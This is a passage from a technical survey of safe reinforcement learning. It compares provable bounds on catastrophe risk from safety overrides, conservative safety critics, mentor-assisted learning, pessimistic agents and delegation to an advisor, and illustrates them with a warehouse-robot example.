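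For a penalty of any other size, the last term is ε divided by the penalty, which is the simple rule without a correction for the return given up for safety. The override always leaves the learner at least one permitted action, because the action with the lowest estimated risk is never riskier than the backup policy's. If a policy sometimes triggers the override, replacing each offending action with a permitted one gives a new policy that never incurs the penalty and keeps collecting nonnegative rewards where the old policy's episode would have ended. The old policy's expected return is therefore lower by at least the penalty times its probability of triggering the override, and this shortfall is at most ε. Without the override, the policy behaves as before until it first takes an action that would have triggered the override, so its extra risk is at most the probability of taking such an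 action.

Suppose the penalty for triggering the override is 100 and the robot's gap in the modified problem is 0.5. Without discounting, the robot proposes a blocked action in at most 0.5% of episodes. Cutting a corner no longer increases its return, because the episode ends before the extra delivery. With exact estimates and a threshold of zero, the robot's collision probability is at most 0.5% if the backup policy never collides when followed from the start. If the backup instead hands control to the human drivers, who hit someone in 0.3% of episodes, the collision probability is at most 0.8%.

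Small errors in the risk estimates can raise the bound more than the gap does. With γ = 0.99, a threshold of 0.0001 adds 1 percentage point to the bound, and errors of up to 0.0001 in the estimates can add another 2. Suitably cautious estimates keep u at zero, and Wagener and colleagues note that pessimistic offline learning can produce such estimates.

If the override stays on after training, the bound does not depend on ε and holds for every policy, however badly trained. The gap matters only when engineers remove the override, for example because it relies on planning that is too slow outside training. The override can reduce task return. If it would block the comparator with probability P, the guarantee on task return loosens by up to 2P/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99 and P = 1%, that is up to 2 out of a possible 100.

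Wagener and colleagues tested the method on two simulated robots. One earned reward for following a circle at high speed but had to stay inside a region smaller than the circle. The other, a running robot, had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. With the override, the running robot violated its constraint orders of magnitude less often during training than it did with three constrained methods. One simple override rule prevented every violation in training, but the policy learned under it was consistently unsafe once the override was turned off. Wagener and colleagues suspect this rule sometimes left the learner no permitted action, in which case the argument above fails.

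### Learning to overestimate risk

*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses no backup policy. Its learner receives a signal only when a catastrophe happens, so it has to fail a few times before it can recognise danger.

The learner trains a safety critic, a neural network that predicts the probability of failure after each action. Training pushes the predictions up for actions the current policy would choose and down for actions in the recorded data, so unfamiliar actions look riskier than they are. This applies pessimism to risk instead of reward. At each step the agent draws up to 100 candidate actions from its policy and takes one whose predicted risk is below a threshold. If no candidate qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest predicted risk.

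Their main theorem bounds the failure probability after every policy update, with high confidence:

p(new policy) ≤ χ + z − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2D) · γA/(1 − γ)².

Here χ is the limit the engineer chose, z is the error in measuring the old policy's failure rate, and Δ is the critic's average overestimate. D limits how much one update can change the policy, and A is the largest change in failure probability that letting the new policy choose the next action can cause in any state. The bound uses no comparator, so it doesn't depend on how safe another policy is.

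The last term can easily make the bound useless. With γ = 0.99 and D = 0.01, it is about 1,400 times A, so it exceeds 1 even if A is 0.001. To cancel it, the critic would then have to overestimate the risk by 0.014 on average, which is 14 times A. Engineers can increase the overestimate, Δ, by giving the pessimistic part of the training more weight, but they can't measure it without knowing the true risk.

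The experimental evidence is more encouraging. On five simulated tasks, including steering through a maze of traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs, the method had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. One method it beat was a standard algorithm with a penalty of 10 for each failure. The limit χ was 3%, six times the 0.5% in the robot example. Even with a limit of zero, the agents failed quite often early in training, when the critic was still inaccurate.

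Bharadhwaj and colleagues also prove that, if the limit shrinks over time at the right rate, the total number of failures grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, so training for four times as long at most doubles the bound on failures. A bound that lets failures keep accumulating may be acceptable when a failure means that a robot arm topples blocks, but not when it means that a robot injures people.

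### Matching a mentor's safety

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) leaves out the task reward. At each of T steps, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates an action. The payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe through all T steps. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's, which equals the agent's extra probability of catastrophe over the whole run. The agent never observes payoffs, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was.

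Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps in which an agent asks for help approaches 0 as T grows, its worst-case probability of catastrophe approaches 1, even with a perfectly safe mentor. In their proof, they divide the possible situations into many sections, each with its own correct action, so that asking for help in one section reveals nothing about the others.

For example, take a hundred million steps, a million sections and 100,000 questions. At least 90% of the sections never receive a question, and the agent guesses wrong there half the time, so it makes about 45 million mistakes. Suppose each mistake carries an average risk of one in four million, which the construction allows. The risks add up to about 11, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11), less than one in 50,000.

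The agent can succeed under two further assumptions. The first is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for standard online learning. The second is local generalisation, which means that copying what the mentor would do in a similar situation changes the risk by at most a constant times the distance between the two situations. The algorithm learns to predict the mentor's actions and asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor chose the predicted action. Learning keeps mistakes rare, and each mistake adds little risk because the agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations.

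If n numbers describe a situation, the extra probability of catastrophe over a run of T steps is at most of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), up to a logarithmic factor. This bound falls as T grows because the agent knows the length of the run in advance and asks for help more times in a longer run. If all other factors are set to one, the bound reaches 1% after a million steps for n = 1 and after 10⁴² steps for n = 10. In both cases the agent asks for help in about a tenth of the steps.

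Local generalisation is a strong assumption in a warehouse. Two camera images may be almost identical except that one shows a foot behind a shelf. The agent's distance measure has to place these situations far apart, or the agent will not ask for help.

The mentor's own accidents also limit what a regret bound can guarantee. The human drivers have only about a 5% chance of completing 1,000 episodes without a collision, so the regret over such a run can't exceed about 5%, even for a robot that is certain to hit someone. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

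#### Adding reward when damage is permanent

In their 2025 paper on irreversible damage, Plaut and colleagues reintroduce the reward. The agent now has a single long run without resets, and its actions affect which states come next. The number of states can be infinite. They prove that, in the limit, the agent's average reward per step is at least as high as the mentor's, while the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question goes to zero. The mentor's reward is measured along its own path from the same start, so permanent damage by the agent counts in full.

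The proof converts one kind of learner into another in three stages:

1. A learner that sees the correct action at every step becomes one that sees it only when it asks.
2. Asking for help in unfamiliar situations turns that learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. Any learner with this guarantee against catastrophe also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor.

The last stage works because the agent never sees the payoffs, so they can't affect its behaviour. A single run therefore satisfies the bound for every payoff function that meets the assumptions, including functions chosen to represent the probabilities of reaching particular states. This does not mean that avoiding disaster in one particular environment is enough to earn a high reward.

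The second stage also improves the trade-off between safety and the number of questions. The extra risk and the share of steps in which the agent asks a question are now both of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). With other factors set to one, the agent can reach an extra risk of 1% while asking in 1% of steps instead of 10%, but for n = 1 it needs a hundred million steps instead of a million.

### Avoiding what has never happened before

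*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent designed to avoid catastrophes that nobody has defined. The agent assigns a prior probability to each of a countable set of world-models and updates these probabilities as it observes the world. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds β, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected return among those models. It tends to ask a mentor when the mentor seems likely to earn much more, and it always asks when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

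Let E be any kind of event that has not happened so far. The probability that the agent ever causes the first such event is at most

(1 − β)/w_E.

Here w_E is the prior probability of the model that matches the true world until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. The bound covers the agent's whole lifetime, except for actions the mentor chooses.

The proof compares this gloomy model with the true one. Both make the same predictions until E happens, so no observation before then can change the ratio of their probabilities. The chance that the true model's probability ever drops to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. Unless the true model's probability drops too far, the gloomy model's probability stays above 1 − β, and the gloomy model remains among those the agent considers. Causing E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

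For example, if w_E is one in a million, keeping the chance of E at or below 1% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻⁸. The agent can then ignore at most a hundred-millionth of its total probability.

Nobody has to describe E to the agent or assign it a loss L, but the protection covers only events that have never happened before. If a driver has already hit someone in the warehouse and rewards continued afterwards, that rules out the model in which a collision ends all reward. A narrower event, such as a first collision in a particular aisle, is still covered, but its model takes longer to describe and would typically have a lower prior probability, which weakens the bound.

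The theorem also applies to welcome events, so a very pessimistic robot probably won't deliver along a new route until the mentor has done so. The agent can still do better than the mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

They also prove that the agent's expected future reward eventually reaches at least what the mentor would earn from the same point, and that the probability of asking the mentor goes to zero. Neither result gives a rate of convergence, and the comparison with the mentor ignores any damage already done. The guarantees assume that the prior contains the true world-model, that every reward stays above some positive minimum, and that a program of limited complexity can recognise E. If the set of models is broad enough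 to make the first assumption plausible, the agent's calculations are intractable.

### Traps that cost a share of all future value

Some guarantees on expected reward force the probability of catastrophe towards zero, provided the catastrophe reduces reward enough. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies traps, which are states that permanently reduce the reward an agent can earn. An agent that learns only by trying actions can't reliably avoid traps, because it can't know in advance which actions lead to them. Kosoy's agent can therefore delegate any action to an advisor.

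Regret here is the optimal policy's expected discounted return minus the agent's, with returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Kosoy proves that this regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), so it approaches zero as the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), grows. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon.

Suppose that falling into a trap costs at least a share c of all future value. Kosoy's regret bound then limits the probability of an avoidable trap to about the regret divided by c, for the same reasons that the simple rule requires:

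- With a long enough horizon, the optimal policy takes no action that loses long-run value, so it never enters an avoidable trap.
- A risky action may bring a short-term gain, but a fixed gain is a vanishing share of the total over a long horizon. The price of safety therefore approaches zero relative to the loss.
- The loss is at least c at the moment the agent enters the trap. Discounting shrinks it for later traps, but within the first 1/(1 − γ) steps it still counts for at least about 37% of its full weight.

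With a regret of 1% and c = 0.5, the probability of an avoidable trap within that time is at most about 1%/(0.37 · 0.5), or 5.4%.

The warehouse robot's collisions are not traps in this sense. Over a long enough run, a single loss of 100 is a negligible share of the total, so vanishing regret on this scale wouldn't prevent a collision unless the collision permanently reduced what the robot could earn, for example by closing the warehouse.

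The advisor must never take an action that loses long-run value, and in every state it must have at least some fixed probability of taking an optimal action. An unsafe advisor can lead to more harm than its own accident rate suggests, because the agent treats an action as safe if the advisor might take it under every hypothesis that the agent still considers possible. If the drivers occasionally cut a dangerous corner, the agent may classify corner-cutting as safe and do it far more often than they do. The first requirement is also hard to meet when a danger is already growing, because any delay then loses long-run value.

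The advisor needn't be skilled. One that picks at random among the safe actions can qualify, provided an optimal action is always among them. The agent still approaches the optimal return. By contrast, the agents of Plaut and colleagues have a guarantee only relative to the mentor's performance.

Kosoy's theorem covers a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor, one of which must be true, with finitely many states and actions. Its regret bound shrinks very slowly as the horizon grows. For example, suppose there are ten hypotheses and ten actions, the advisor chooses an optimal action at least 10% of the time, and ordinary mistakes lose up to nine steps' reward. If the bound's unspecified constant is one, guaranteeing a regret of 1% requires a horizon of about 5 × 10¹⁶ steps.

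### What each guarantee needs

| Guarantee | What it bounds | Relative to | What people must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override, Wagener and colleagues | Discounted risk of the learned policy | The backup policy's risk | A definition of catastrophe, a safe backup policy and accurate risk estimates |
| Safety critic, Bharadhwaj and colleagues | Risk after each policy update | A chosen limit | A signal for each catastrophe and tolerance for some failures |
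| Asking for help, Plaut and colleagues | Extra risk over the whole run | The mentor's risk | A safe mentor, a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and a measure of similarity |
| Pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter | Chance of causing an unprecedented event | No comparator, but the mentor's actions are exempt | A prior that contains the true world and a mentor who won't cause the event |
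| Delegation, Kosoy | Regret, and through it avoidable traps | The optimal policy | A finite list of hypotheses that contains the truth, and an advisor that avoids traps |

For the warehouse robot, the override is the most practical choice. Engineers can define a collision, and a robot that brakes in time is easier to build than one that asks for help at the right moments. Methods that rely on a mentor are more attractive when nobody can list the disasters beforehand, because the mentor's behaviour then takes the place of a definition. But a mentor can't warn of a danger they don't recognise.

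Engineers who choose the override still have to show that the backup policy is safe, for example by testing it over many episodes. Because the backup policy stays fixed, engineers can reuse the results for every policy that later runs with the override on. The test covers only the backup policy's risk from the start of an episode, so engineers also have to check the risk estimates in the states where the override would act, such as when the robot is approaching a blind corner at full speed.
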